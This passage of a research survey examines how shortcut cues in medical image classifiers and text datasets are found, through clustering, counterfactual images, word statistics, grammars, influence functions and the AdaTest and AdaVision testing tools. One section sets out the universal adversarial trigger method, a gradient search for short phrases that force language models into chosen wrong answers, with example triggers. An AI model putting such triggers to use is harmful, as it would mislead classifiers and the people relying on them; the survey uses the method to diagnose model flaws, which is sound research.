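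This is a rediscovery, since the team already had the drain labels and used them to score the clusters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not ask anyone who didn't know about the drains to look at the clusters. That person would have found the task difficult, because they would have had to notice something missing from the group with many errors.

The method also failed on a second dataset, made up of limb X-rays. Metal hardware appeared in 29 percent of one cluster and 26 percent of the other, and degenerative disease in 12 and 8 percent. According to the paper, clustering can detect several of the groups that people had found, but the figures support this only for drains.

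Neither the radiologist nor the clustering confirmed that the network relied on the drain. Treated cases might be easier to recognise for other reasons, and nobody removed a drain from an image to check. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence, using an automatic search for slices. Its researchers suspected drains partly because of earlier papers, so this was another rediscovery. They found that networks gave higher scores for pneumothorax when a drain was present, even in patients without a pneumothorax. Drains therefore don't matter only because treated pneumothoraces look more obvious, though patients with drains may differ in other ways. The paper also identifies ECG wires as a likely shortcut for atelectasis, another form of lung collapse. This would be at most a new example of an object that accompanies the class.

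A network has to represent a cue in order to use it, so clustering its internal features may reveal shortcuts based on how a scan was taken. In the features that Zech and colleagues examined, the hospital accounted for more of the variation than pneumonia did. Some researchers doubt that clustering can find such cues. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training encourages networks to ignore differences in how scans were taken, so the features may not contain them. This concern is reasonable for differences in image quality that reduce a network's accuracy without serving as a cue, but it is less convincing for shortcuts.

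### What clinicians made of generated scans

The clearest example of clinicians naming cues from generated images comes from dermatology. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues generated altered versions of skin pictures to show what would change a classifier's answer, then had dermatologists judge the changes. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five classifiers used the lesion's pigmentation, as dermatologists do, but also the surrounding skin's texture and the picture's colour balance.

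Roxana Daneshjou, one of the dermatologists who described the images, told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that a classifier had wrongly associated hairiness with melanoma. Her judgement relies on dermatologists' knowledge of where melanomas grow. Under the grading rule, skin texture and hair are background cues and colour balance is a property of the whole picture, so all three are at most new instances.

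It is hard to find a case from 2025 or 2026 in which generated scans showed clinicians a confirmed shortcut they had not already listed. In several recent papers, clinicians instead judged whether generated images looked real. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), ophthalmologists could hardly tell generated retinal scans from genuine ones. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves for future work whether clinicians find such images useful for checking a model.

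Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, come closer. Their method, MoPaDi, turns a small square of a tissue slide into a list of 512 numbers, z, from which a generator can rebuild the picture. To alter the picture, the program moves z in the direction d that raises the classifier's score for another class:

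ẑ = z + α × 512 × d

Here α sets the size of the change. The model then generates a new picture from ẑ and a noise version of the original picture, which preserves details unrelated to the change.

The researchers showed pathologists the transition from each original image to its altered version and asked which features appeared or disappeared. They didn't specify in advance which feature the program or the pathologists should find, so the search was open-ended, and the pathologists identified the features. But the researchers' outline of the study doesn't mention recording the pathologists' expectations beforehand, so it isn't clear whether any feature they named was new to them.

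One of the tasks was to predict microsatellite instability, a genetic property of some bowel tumours, from how the tissue looks. Laboratories stain tissue differently, so a classifier could use the stain as a shortcut. Žigutytė and colleagues separated changes in stain from changes in tissue structure and found that structure accounted for most of the shift in the classifier's predictions. This is evidence against one suspected shortcut, so the finding gets none of the three grades. It doesn't prove that the structural changes reflect biology, because hospitals may also differ in how they select and prepare tissue. The researchers treat the altered images as explanations of the classifier and look to other evidence for the biology.

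### A shortcut or an unknown medical sign

A bird expert who sees a feeder in a generated picture of a hummingbird knows that the feeder isn't part of the bird. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar change in a scan can't be as sure what it means, because it may be a side effect of how hospitals took the pictures or a real sign of disease that nobody has described.

The problem is greatest when a network predicts something that doctors don't normally read from a scan. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* used generated images to examine classifiers that predict heart disease risk factors from retinal photographs, and a patient's race from chest X-rays. Such tasks have no established list of signs to compare the cues with, so doctors who rejected every cue they didn't recognise would also reject any genuine discovery.

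The grading rule tests whether the link between a cue and a disease would survive if other people collected the data. This helps identify side markers and stains as shortcuts, but not chest drains, which accompany pneumothorax in hospitals everywhere. For a diagnostic tool, it also matters whether the cue is present before anyone has diagnosed or treated the disease. A collapsed lung meets this condition, but a drain doesn't, because it is inserted as treatment.

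A patient's sex passes both tests if a disease is more common in one sex. Doctors may properly take sex into account, but a network meant to find evidence of COVID-19 in the lungs is using a shortcut if it relies on sex. Signs of other diseases raise a similar difficulty. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a program that adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray, and radiologists judged the results realistic 93 percent of the time. The researchers found that networks used signs of one disease as evidence for another. The two diseases may well occur together, so the link can be biologically real, but a patient can have one without the other. Because the user chooses which finding to add, the program tests a suspected cue and does not search for cues automatically.

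A strange change may also come from the image generator. Rahman and colleagues built a generator with a control for each of seven features on a dermatologist's checklist, such as pigmentation and a blue-whitish veil. Turning up "pigmentation" changed a separate network's score for the veil more than its score for pigmentation, so a classifier's response to the control could not be attributed to pigmentation alone. The generator also produced unnatural colours in about 80 percent of its first test pictures, which the researchers fixed by correcting the random noise it starts from. Someone who saw the uncorrected pictures might have concluded that a melanoma classifier relied on colour.

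To test how meaningful such responses are, they trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which carried no information about melanoma. Some of these classifiers still showed statistically significant responses to the controls. After adjusting for differences in score scale, the real melanoma classifiers responded to the pigmentation control about four times as strongly as the shuffled-label ones. A team could run the same check before showing generated scans to clinicians, and set aside any cue that affects the shuffled-label classifiers as much as the real one.

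## Unexpected words and phrases in text datasets

A program can look for shortcuts in a text dataset by counting how often each word occurs with each label. This takes less computation than clustering heatmaps or generating altered scans, but researchers still have to test or search the model itself to find out which cues it uses.

### Giveaway words in sentence pairs

SNLI is a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers read a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote three new sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). The hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the label, because the same sentence, such as "A man is asleep", can contradict one caption and follow from another.

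Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the captions. The classifier labeled 67.0 percent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, a later collection with more varied premises, it scored 52 to 54 percent, compared with about 35 percent for the most common label.

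To find out which words gave the labels away, the researchers ranked every word by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. If a word is equally common under all three labels, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. Because a third of the hypotheses are contradictions, a word that occurs only in contradictions has a fraction of 3 and a PMI of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

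PMI alone favours rare words. A misspelling that occurs once gets the highest possible score, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. If a word occurs five times, always in contradictions, its counts for the three labels become 105, 100 and 100, and the fraction inside PMI's logarithm falls from 3 to about 1.03. For a word that occurs 5,000 times, 80 percent of them in contradictions, the fraction is still about 2.3.

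High-ranking words for contradiction included "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat". For entailment they included "outdoors", "animal" and "instrument", and for neutral "tall", "sad" and "because". Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers used simple rules to write sentences quickly, such as replacing "dog" with "animal" to write something true. To write something false, they said the person was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity, or changed the dog to a cat. Each of SNLI's top five contradiction words occurs in at most 3.2 percent of the contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many small cues.

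Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did a similar study of ten datasets at about the same time, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They scored words by p(label | word), the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label. For any one label, this score ranks words the same way as PMI without the added counts, because PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the label's overall frequency. Many of the highest-scoring words were rare, so they left out words that occurred fewer than five times and ranked the remaining high-scoring words by frequency. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses they counted, always in a contradiction. Three of their top ten contradiction words were about sleeping, and four others ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty") could be used to deny many different premises.

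A list of giveaway words can miss some shortcuts, as it did in FN+, one of the ten datasets. Its makers used a program to replace words in sentences with supposed paraphrases. A model that saw only the hypotheses beat always guessing the most common label by 3.6 points, though the dataset had few frequent giveaway words. In a sample that Poliak and colleagues read, 88 percent of the hypotheses the model correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. The model may have learned that broken grammar signals a bad paraphrase, which a ranking of single words cannot represent.

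### What people suspected beforehand

By 2018, researchers had good reason to suspect that hypotheses alone might reveal the label. A 2014 study of SICK, an older collection of sentence pairs, had found that negation was highly predictive of the label. In 2017, researchers found that models could choose the right ending for a short story from the endings alone, and that length, sentiment and negation were enough to do well. Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith worked on one of those studies and were also on Gururangan's team.

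The suspicion didn't include particular words such as "outdoors" or "cat". Neither 2018 paper cites an earlier list of giveaway words for SNLI, although Poliak and colleagues credit an unpublished student project with making the same observations independently. The negation words are new instances of a known cue, because people had already reported negation in other datasets. The remaining words are also new instances of a known kind of cue, in which data collection links a word to a label. The header words in the newsgroup posts were an earlier case.

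Someone who had read the crowd workers' instructions might have guessed several of these words. The instructions gave one worked example, which paired the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors." This supports the advice to collect guesses from whoever wrote the labelling instructions.

To see whether models relied on such cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second. The gap is indirect evidence that the models relied on the cues, since the second group may be harder for other reasons. The score of 72.7 percent is still far better than guessing, so the models also used the caption to some extent.

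Similar words keep turning up in later studies:

- *IndoNLI* (2021) reports PMI scores for sentence pairs in Indonesian. In the part written by ordinary workers, the top three words were all negations. In the part written by experts, only one was.
- *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) examines hypotheses that language models wrote. They also had giveaway words, including negations, and many of the words came straight from the prompt, much as "outdoors" may have come from the workers' instructions.
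- *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest cues for contradiction. For SNLI, these are rediscoveries.

### Learning a grammar from the sentences

A list of single words can't show that the "man" in one sentence became a "woman" in the next. Friedman and colleagues wanted to find patterns of this sort without naming them in advance. Their method has five steps:

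1. Learn a grammar from the dataset's sentences, without using the labels.
2. Find the most likely tree for each sentence, which shows how the grammar's rules build it.
3. Treat each subtree as a yes/no feature, which an example either contains or doesn't.
4. Rank the features by their mutual information with the label.
5. Group the top features by the symbol at the root of the subtree and by the label they favour.

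The grammar has 96 symbols, each with rules for what it can turn into, such as two other symbols or a word. Each rule has a probability. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the probability of a sentence is the sum over all the trees that produce it. Training adjusts the rules to make the dataset's sentences as probable as possible. The symbols are labeled only with numbers, so a person has to look at the phrases each one produces and decide what they have in common.

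For datasets of sentence pairs, one tree generates both sentences. Each end of the tree holds a pair of words, such as man/woman, or a word paired with nothing, which represents an addition or a deletion. This method is slow for long sentences, so the researchers left out the longest pairs, about 20 percent of SNLI.

Mutual information measures how much a feature reveals about the label on average:

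I(Z; Y) = Σ_z Σ_y p(z, y) × log₂ [ p(z, y) / (p(z) × p(y)) ]

Z is 1 if the example contains the subtree and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is the label. Mutual information uses the same logarithm as PMI but averages it over every combination of Z and Y, weighted by how often each combination occurs, so a cue has to be both common and informative to score well.

### Why a rarer cue can rank higher

IMDb is a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Friedman and colleagues found that 1,412 of its training reviews contained phrases about a film's length, such as "90 minutes", and 76.7 percent of these were negative. High ratings, such as "10/10", appeared in 486 training reviews, and 98.8 percent of these were positive.

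To compare the two scores, assume 25,000 training reviews, half of them positive. Before anyone reads a review, the uncertainty about its label is 1 bit. If a share q of the reviews containing a phrase have one label, the uncertainty that remains is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty, so we can calculate it in two parts, one for reviews with the phrase and one for reviews without it.

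| | Film length | High rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with the phrase | 1,412 (5.6 percent) | 486 (1.9 percent) |
| Uncertainty left in those reviews | 0.783 bits | 0.094 bits |
| Reduction in each of those reviews | 0.217 bits | 0.906 bits |
| That reduction, averaged over all reviews | 0.0122 bits | 0.0176 bits |
| Added by reviews without the phrase | 0.0007 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| Mutual information | about 0.013 bits | about 0.018 bits |

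Film-length phrases are 2.9 times as common as high ratings, but a high rating provides 4.2 times as much information per occurrence, so it ranks higher. At the same purity, film-length phrases would have needed to appear in about 1,900 reviews to rank equally.

The researchers' longer list for IMDb has about 50 groups of phrases. High ratings come 19th and film length 27th, so someone who read only the top ten would have missed both cues. Most of the groups above them contain plain praise or blame, such as "so bad" and "a great movie".

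Another option is to show each pattern's frequency and purity separately, as the interactive program described in *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does. A pattern's coverage is the number of examples that contain it, and its productivity is the share of those examples that have the pattern's most common label. The film-length pattern has higher coverage than the high-ratings pattern but lower productivity.

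Jin and colleagues developed ShortcutLens with a team that had built a Chinese test of spatial reasoning. Simple models had reached human-level scores on the test, which made the team suspicious. Before ShortcutLens, the team looked for shortcuts by reading difficult questions that a model got right, guessing which words had helped and counting those words. ShortcutLens generates candidate shortcuts automatically. Each is one word, or two words a fixed distance apart, together with their parts of speech. A grammar can represent a wider range of patterns, but these are easy to read.

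### Which finds were new

Friedman and colleagues mention some cues that earlier researchers had reported and others for which they cite no earlier report.

| Dataset | Cue | Earlier report cited? | Evidence that a model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Numerical ratings | Yes | Changing the rating changes predictions |
| IMDb | Film length, actors' names | No | None |
| SNLI | Opposites, such as "man" and "woman" | Only for simpler cues | Edited sentences mislead the model |
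| Quora questions | Shared words | Yes | Lower accuracy where the cue misleads |
| Quora questions | Recurring topics | No | Lower accuracy where the cue misleads |

Earlier work had already found the ratings, but the grammar described them more fully. One grammar symbol produced "8/10", "my grade: d", "my vote is eight" and ratings in stars. A ranking of single words would have scattered these across the list.

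In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested how ratings in film reviews affect BERT's sentiment predictions. They took 100 reviews that contained a rating and subtracted each rating from ten, so that a 9 became a 1. This changed BERT's prediction for 34 percent of the reviews, while removing the rating changed only 9 percent. The difference suggests that BERT could usually judge a review from its other words but sometimes followed the rating when it contradicted them. Relying on the rating is a shortcut only if the task is to work out sentiment from the rest of the review. For someone who just wants to know whether the reviewer liked the film, the rating is the best evidence available.

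Mentions of film length may be a new example of a shortcut that reflects a real-world pattern, since people who dislike a film probably complain about the time it took, whichever website they use. They may not be a shortcut at all, because "I turned it off after 30 minutes" expresses an opinion. Friedman and colleagues didn't test any model on the IMDb cues, so they didn't establish that a classifier responds to "90 minutes" in a neutral sentence.

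The names are a clearer case of a cue unrelated to the task. Reviews that mentioned Steven Seagal or Uwe Boll were mostly negative, and those that mentioned James Stewart or Walter Matthau were mostly positive, but a favorable review of a Seagal film should still be classified as positive. The names are at most a new example of a known kind of shortcut, since Ribeiro and colleagues had already found that a newsgroup classifier relied on the names of frequent posters. These cues were also not tested on a model.

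For SNLI, Friedman and colleagues compared their patterns with simpler versions of the same cue. The comparison for opposite subjects, such as man/woman and dog/cat, shows what the grammar adds:

| Form of the cue | Training pairs with it | Share that are contradictions | BERT's accuracy on contradictions | BERT's accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subject replaces the other | 1,235 | 91 percent | 96.9 | 61.5 |
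| The two words occur anywhere in the pair | 3,299 | 66 percent | 95.5 | 81.1 |
| The second word occurs in the hypothesis | 28,372 | 36 percent | 88.2 | 84.2 |

A third of all pairs are contradictions, and the word "woman" in a hypothesis barely changes that likelihood, but when "woman" replaces "man" from the premise, the pair is almost always a contradiction. The 61.5 percent figure is imprecise because few pairs go against this pattern. There were only 108 in the training data and probably about a quarter as many in the data used for this test.

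Friedman and colleagues then edited sentences to test the cue directly. For the premise "Two black dogs splash around on the beach", they changed the hypothesis to "The dogs are playing with a white ball." The correct answer is neutral, because "white" describes the ball. BERT answered "contradiction" to at least one edited version for 71.1 percent of the 281 pairs. Counting a pair as a failure if any version fails gives a higher rate than counting single sentences would. Even so, BERT clearly responded to opposite adjectives regardless of what they described. Adding an adjective such as "sad" to a contradiction caused errors for 45.6 percent of pairs, usually a sign that BERT had learned to associate added detail with the neutral label. Both are new examples of shortcuts based on a match between parts of the input that comes from how people wrote the data.

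The fourth dataset, QQP, contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled by whether they ask the same thing. People already knew that paraphrases tend to share words. The grammar recovered this only indirectly, through many separate pairs of matching words. It also found topics that occur often in the dataset, including New Year's resolutions, a third world war and the 2016 US presidential election. Of the pairs in which both questions mentioned the same one of these topics, 82.9 percent were paraphrases.

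BERT classified 98.4 percent of those paraphrases correctly, but only 56.9 percent of the non-paraphrase pairs on the same topics. This gap is consistent with a shortcut, but two different questions about the same election may also be hard to tell apart. Friedman and colleagues did not edit any Quora questions to separate the two explanations, so the topics are an unconfirmed candidate for a new shortcut. The grammar wasn't needed to find the topics, because checking whether both questions contained the same phrase gave almost identical results.

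### Header words and trigger phrases

Other searches start from a trained model. An early example is the use of LIME to find the header words in newsgroup posts. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) repeats the example with a different classifier. Removing the word "Posting" from one message lowered the estimated probability of the atheism label from 0.58 to 0.43. The word was split between the classes as unevenly in the test messages as in the training messages, which explains why a high test score did not reveal the shortcut.

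A word count would have exposed the problem with "Posting", because nearly all the training messages containing the word were about atheism. If the two classes were the same size, the word's mutual information with the label would be about 0.25 bits, roughly 14 times the score of high ratings in IMDb. Ribeiro and colleagues write that the dataset's problems are not evident from studying the raw data, which may be true of reading messages one by one. LIME's contribution was to show that a classifier relied on "Posting".

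Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short phrases that push a model towards a chosen wrong answer whatever text they are attached to. The search begins with a filler such as "the the the" in front of every input. It then calculates the gradient ∇L, which shows how the model's distance from the chosen answer would change if the numbers that represent each filler word changed slightly. For a word with the representation e, it picks the replacement e′ from the vocabulary that minimises

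(e′ − e) · ∇L

It repeats this over many batches of examples until the phrase stops improving. Nobody has to suggest a word.

An automated search found that adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis made one model label 99.43 percent of entailed pairs in SNLI as contradictions. Other words it found for entailed pairs included "never", "sad" and "championship". The words also caused errors in a model that the search hadn't used, which suggests that the cause lay in the models' shared training data.

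Most of these words ranked high on PMI, and "nobody" ranked first, so they are largely rediscoveries. But the search involved adding the words to hypotheses and measuring the effect on the model, which the 2018 studies had not done. Wallace and colleagues also put high-ranking words from the PMI list in front of entailed hypotheses. The model's accuracy fell to 2.26 percent with "no", 1.45 percent with "tv" and 3.77 percent with "naked". The result for "tv" is more convincing because the word doesn't contradict anything, whereas adding "no" might turn a true sentence into a false one.

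The search was much less successful at making models answer "entailment". The researchers suspect that models choose that label when the two sentences share many words. A fixed phrase can't increase the word overlap in every pair, so a search for trigger phrases would miss this shortcut, which is one of the best known in the dataset.

For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the search. It returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut one model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which had a similar effect on negative ones. Fiennes is an actor's surname and Blutarsky is a film character, so names may have contributed here too. But the search optimises the words together and doesn't require the phrase to occur in real text, so the phrase's effect isn't good evidence about the effect of any single word.

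The most informative results came from SQuAD, a collection of questions that models answer by selecting words from a paragraph. The researchers chose a false answer for each type of question and searched for words to put around it. For questions beginning with "where", the false answer was "new york", and a model selected it in 46.7 percent of cases. Replacing only "new york" with "los angeles" raised this to 49.2 percent, so the model's selection depended mostly on the surrounding words.

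Word counts only partly explain these triggers. The trigger for "why" questions includes "because", the word most strongly associated with the text just before answers to those questions. But the trigger for "who" questions includes "how", which never occurs in the four words before a real answer to such a question. The best trigger built from the most strongly associated words alone was only slightly more effective than inserting the bare answer.

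The researchers then shortened every question to its first word, such as "where?". The triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96 percent of the time for "why". The model was choosing text that looked like the right type of answer. Other researchers had reported this shortcut in 2018, so it was a rediscovery. The model's dependence on the words around the answer is more likely to be new, though at most it is a new example of a known kind of shortcut.

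### Tracing predictions to training examples

An influence function estimates how a model's prediction would change if one training example were missing. A program can then list the examples that mattered most, and a person can look for what they share. The influence of training example i on a prediction is approximately

∇L(prediction) · H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

where ∇L shows how the model's error changes with its parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident.

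The mathematics guarantees this only for models simpler than BERT, so *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) checked it by retraining. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of the training data lowered BERT's confidence in its judgements of sentence pairs by 11.6 percent on average, while removing a random tenth barely changed it.

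They applied the method to the test sentences that McCoy and colleagues built to expose reliance on shared words. For the pair "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager," the most influential training pairs were about unrelated subjects, but the two sentences in each pair shared many words. One such pair was "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price."

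The researchers already knew about this cue and chose test sentences designed around it, so they rediscovered it. They acknowledge that seeing a cue in the influential examples isn't enough to conclude that the model used it, and their results support that caution. The link between influence and shared words was just as strong when the model had answered "not entailed", which is the opposite of what the shortcut predicts. The link was only about a fifth as strong for 50 ordinary sentence pairs. The paper therefore contributes a way to measure a suspected cue for individual predictions.

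Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that someone who sees only a list of influential examples still has to work out what made them influential. Their method highlights the words responsible in each example and counts how often they recur. They report three cues as previously unknown. Two are in a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and one is in a collection of yes/no questions.

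After words on a list of hate-speech terms were excluded, the highest-ranking words and symbols in the tweets included "@", "white", "trash", "!" and "you". Masking "white" changed BERT's answer for 33.3 percent of the tweets that contained it. The figure was 13.6 percent for "you" and 7.6 percent for "!". Masking a random word changed the answer for 1.8 percent of tweets.

This is good evidence that the model uses the words, but some of them may not be shortcuts. "White" and "trash" together form an insult, which is easy to miss in a list of single words. The exclamation mark is a more plausible shortcut. It is a new example of a cue that occurs with the class in real life, since angry people tend to use more exclamation marks. Simple counts would also have revealed some of these cues, since "trash" ranked high on PMI too.

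Among the yes/no questions, Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that training questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" strongly influenced BERT's answers to other questions of that form. When they reworded these questions as "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, BERT reversed only 23 percent. That is a serious failure, but the form of the question doesn't predict the answer in this dataset, as they acknowledge in a footnote. A spurious feature has to predict the label, so this finding gets none of the three grades.

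### Using a language model to describe the difference

In all of these searches, a person had to describe what the search found, and these descriptions aren't always accurate. For example, Friedman and colleagues described some names as "positive actors", but one of them, Philo Vance, is a fictional detective.

Language models can also do this step. Friedman and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Zhong and colleagues, who trained a neural network to describe in a sentence how two sets of texts differ. Both methods led to the same finding about SUBJ, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences. The subjective sentences came from film reviews and the objective ones from plot summaries, so phrases such as "this movie" and "his wife" are strong clues to the label. This was also a rediscovery, because the dataset's makers had already explained where the sentences came from.

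Sparse autoencoders could supply other candidates. Researchers train these networks to split a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active on any one text. A program could rank the features by mutual information with the label, as Friedman and colleagues ranked subtrees, and a language model could describe the texts that activate the top ones. This search might find topic or tone, which are hard to express as a grammar rule. Researchers would still need to test the results with an intervention, and the descriptions could be wrong.

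Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 search also used a language model to propose patterns, and its most promising find was the frequent use of "you" in toxic comments. Five years earlier, Pezeshkpour and colleagues had reported "you" as a cue for offensive tweets, with a masking test. The later find is a rediscovery if offensive tweets and toxic comments count as the same class. Otherwise it is a new instance, though the earlier work on tweets gave reason to expect it.

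## Generated test cases for image and text models

A language model can write new inputs as well as describe patterns in existing ones. In the searches below, a generator proposes inputs, a program runs the target model on them and keeps the ones the model gets wrong, and the generator uses these failures to propose similar inputs. Researchers have built such loops for text and image classifiers, models that answer questions about pictures, and reward models that grade a language model's answers. Unlike the generated scans that clinicians examined, these inputs don't have to start from a real example.

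A generator can produce many more exceptions than the few in a test set. For the potato classifier, it could produce thousands of images of blighted leaves in fields. However, an automated search for failures finds failures of every sort, and many of those below don't count as shortcuts because no cue has been identified.

### AdaTest: a language model writes the tests

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced AdaTest, in which the language model GPT-3 writes tests and a person judges them. Each test pairs an input with an expectation, for example that a sentiment classifier shouldn't label "I am a racial minority" negative. One round has four steps:

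1. The program puts about seven tests from one topic into GPT-3's prompt. The tests that the target model fails worst tend to go near the end, where they influence the output most.
2. GPT-3 writes many more tests like them, typically 25 to 150.
3. The program runs the target model on the new tests and sorts them by how badly it fails.
4. The person reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and may group them into subtopics.

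The tests the person keeps go into later prompts. One participant began with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier gave no chance of being positive. Further rounds led to "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier labeled positive with 94 percent confidence. The person's judgement matters because GPT-3 can be wrong about how a sentence should be classified. For instance, it generated a test in which "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative.

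Ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing tested a commercial sentiment classifier and an autocomplete tool based on GPT-2, an older language model. They used both AdaTest and CheckList, a tool for writing behavioural checklists from templates, and had eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, by a single test.

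In another study, 24 people in the United States with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative, looked for harmless political statements that a toxicity classifier labelled toxic. For each topic, they spent five minutes writing statements themselves, with the classifier's score updating as they typed, and then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Because AdaTest always came second, part of the gain may come from practice, though Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

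The participants' own knowledge also affected the results. Six other people judged whether they could see themselves appropriately posting the statements. They approved statements twice as often when the writers had expressed their own political views as when the writers had imitated the other side.

### How much the starting topic decided

Both studies show that AdaTest finds failures that existing tests had missed within a familiar topic. Earlier CheckList tests covered clearly positive sentences and negated positive ones, and the same sentiment classifier failed 4 percent of the first kind and 0 percent of the second. AdaTest's users found many failures in these topics. The classifier labelled "I really liked this place" positive, but "I really like this place" neutral. The experimenters chose the topics in both studies, so the results can't show whether AdaTest leads people to topics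 they hadn't considered.

Better evidence that AdaTest finds new topics comes from a company team building a model to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already tested the model with CheckList and used GPT-3 to write extra training data. Two members then used AdaTest for an hour and found failures in several topics they hadn't thought to test, including sentences like "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". They also found that the model still labeled some sentences about waiting as tasks, a problem they believed they had fixed.

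The team's earlier checklist is much like a record of their guesses. It tested whether changing a person's name affected the answer, but not whether replacing the name with "I" did. AdaTest found that the model failed when the name was replaced with "I". This is one team's experience and not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a generator can help experienced testers find failures that their own list misses.

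Few of these failures are clearly shortcuts. Nobody identified a cue that explains why "like" and "liked" get different labels. A shortcut is more likely in the case of "I am a racial minority", which Microsoft's sentiment classifier labelled negative. The CheckList tests that AdaTest started from had not revealed failures of this type. Words for minority groups may accompany complaints in the training data, but no one outside the company can check this. Even if they do, the failure would be at most a new instance of a known shortcut, since researchers had already reported that toxicity classifiers respond to the names of groups.

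The clearest shortcuts in the study arose when Ribeiro and Lundberg tried to repair models. They trained a sentiment classifier on tests it had failed, including neutral statements about immigration. The classifier then often labeled sentences about immigration "neutral", even "I oppose the Muslim ban". Training a question-comparison model on pairs such as "more patient" and "less irritable" led it to treat "more British" and "less American" as equivalent. Another round of AdaTest exposed these shortcuts, which is a further reason to repeat the search after each repair.

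### AdaVision: searching for difficult photographs

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, applied the same idea to images with a program called AdaVision. It retrieves pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion web images, rather than generating them. A person types a topic such as "stop sign", AdaVision fetches matching pictures and runs the target model on them, and the person marks each result as a pass, a failure or off-topic.

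For the next round, AdaVision combines the topic with earlier results. CLIP represents both text and images as lists of numbers, so the program can calculate a query that lies between them:

q = [sin((1 − λ)θ) × q_images + sin(λθ) × q_text] / sin θ

Here q_text represents the topic, q_images is a random mix of up to three earlier pictures, preferably failures, and θ is the angle between the two. The program picks λ at random between 0 and 1. Values near 0 retrieve pictures like the earlier failures, and values near 1 retrieve pictures close to the typed topic.

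GPT-3 also suggests topics in response to prompts that people wrote. One prompt asks for unexpected places to see the object. Another asks for things usually found with it, and relying on such things is among the best-documented kinds of shortcut. Whoever wrote that prompt had already thought of this kind of shortcut, though users didn't have to think of the particular accompanying object.

The user study had 40 participants who had taken at least one graduate course in a relevant field. Sixteen tested an image classifier on bananas and brooms, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested a captioning model on kitchens and primary schools. Each participant used the full program for one category and a reduced version for the other, with 15 to 20 minutes for each. The reduced version retrieved pictures by topic name alone and had no automatic labelling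 or suggestions from GPT-3.

A topic counted as a bug once it contained at least eight failures for the detector, or ten for the other models.

| | AdaVision | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who found at least one bug | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Participants who found two or more | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

Participants also found nearly twice as many individual failures with AdaVision. The versions differed in three features, but a separate test on 12 broad topics showed that adaptive retrieval helps on its own.

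Participants started from categories the experimenters had chosen, such as bananas and brooms, but the most interesting shortcuts they found involved other classes. The classifier labelled some pictures of bananas on kitchen counters "microwave", although they contained no microwave, and some pictures of witches on brooms "cauldron". Gao and colleagues say it associates counters with microwaves and witch hats with cauldrons.

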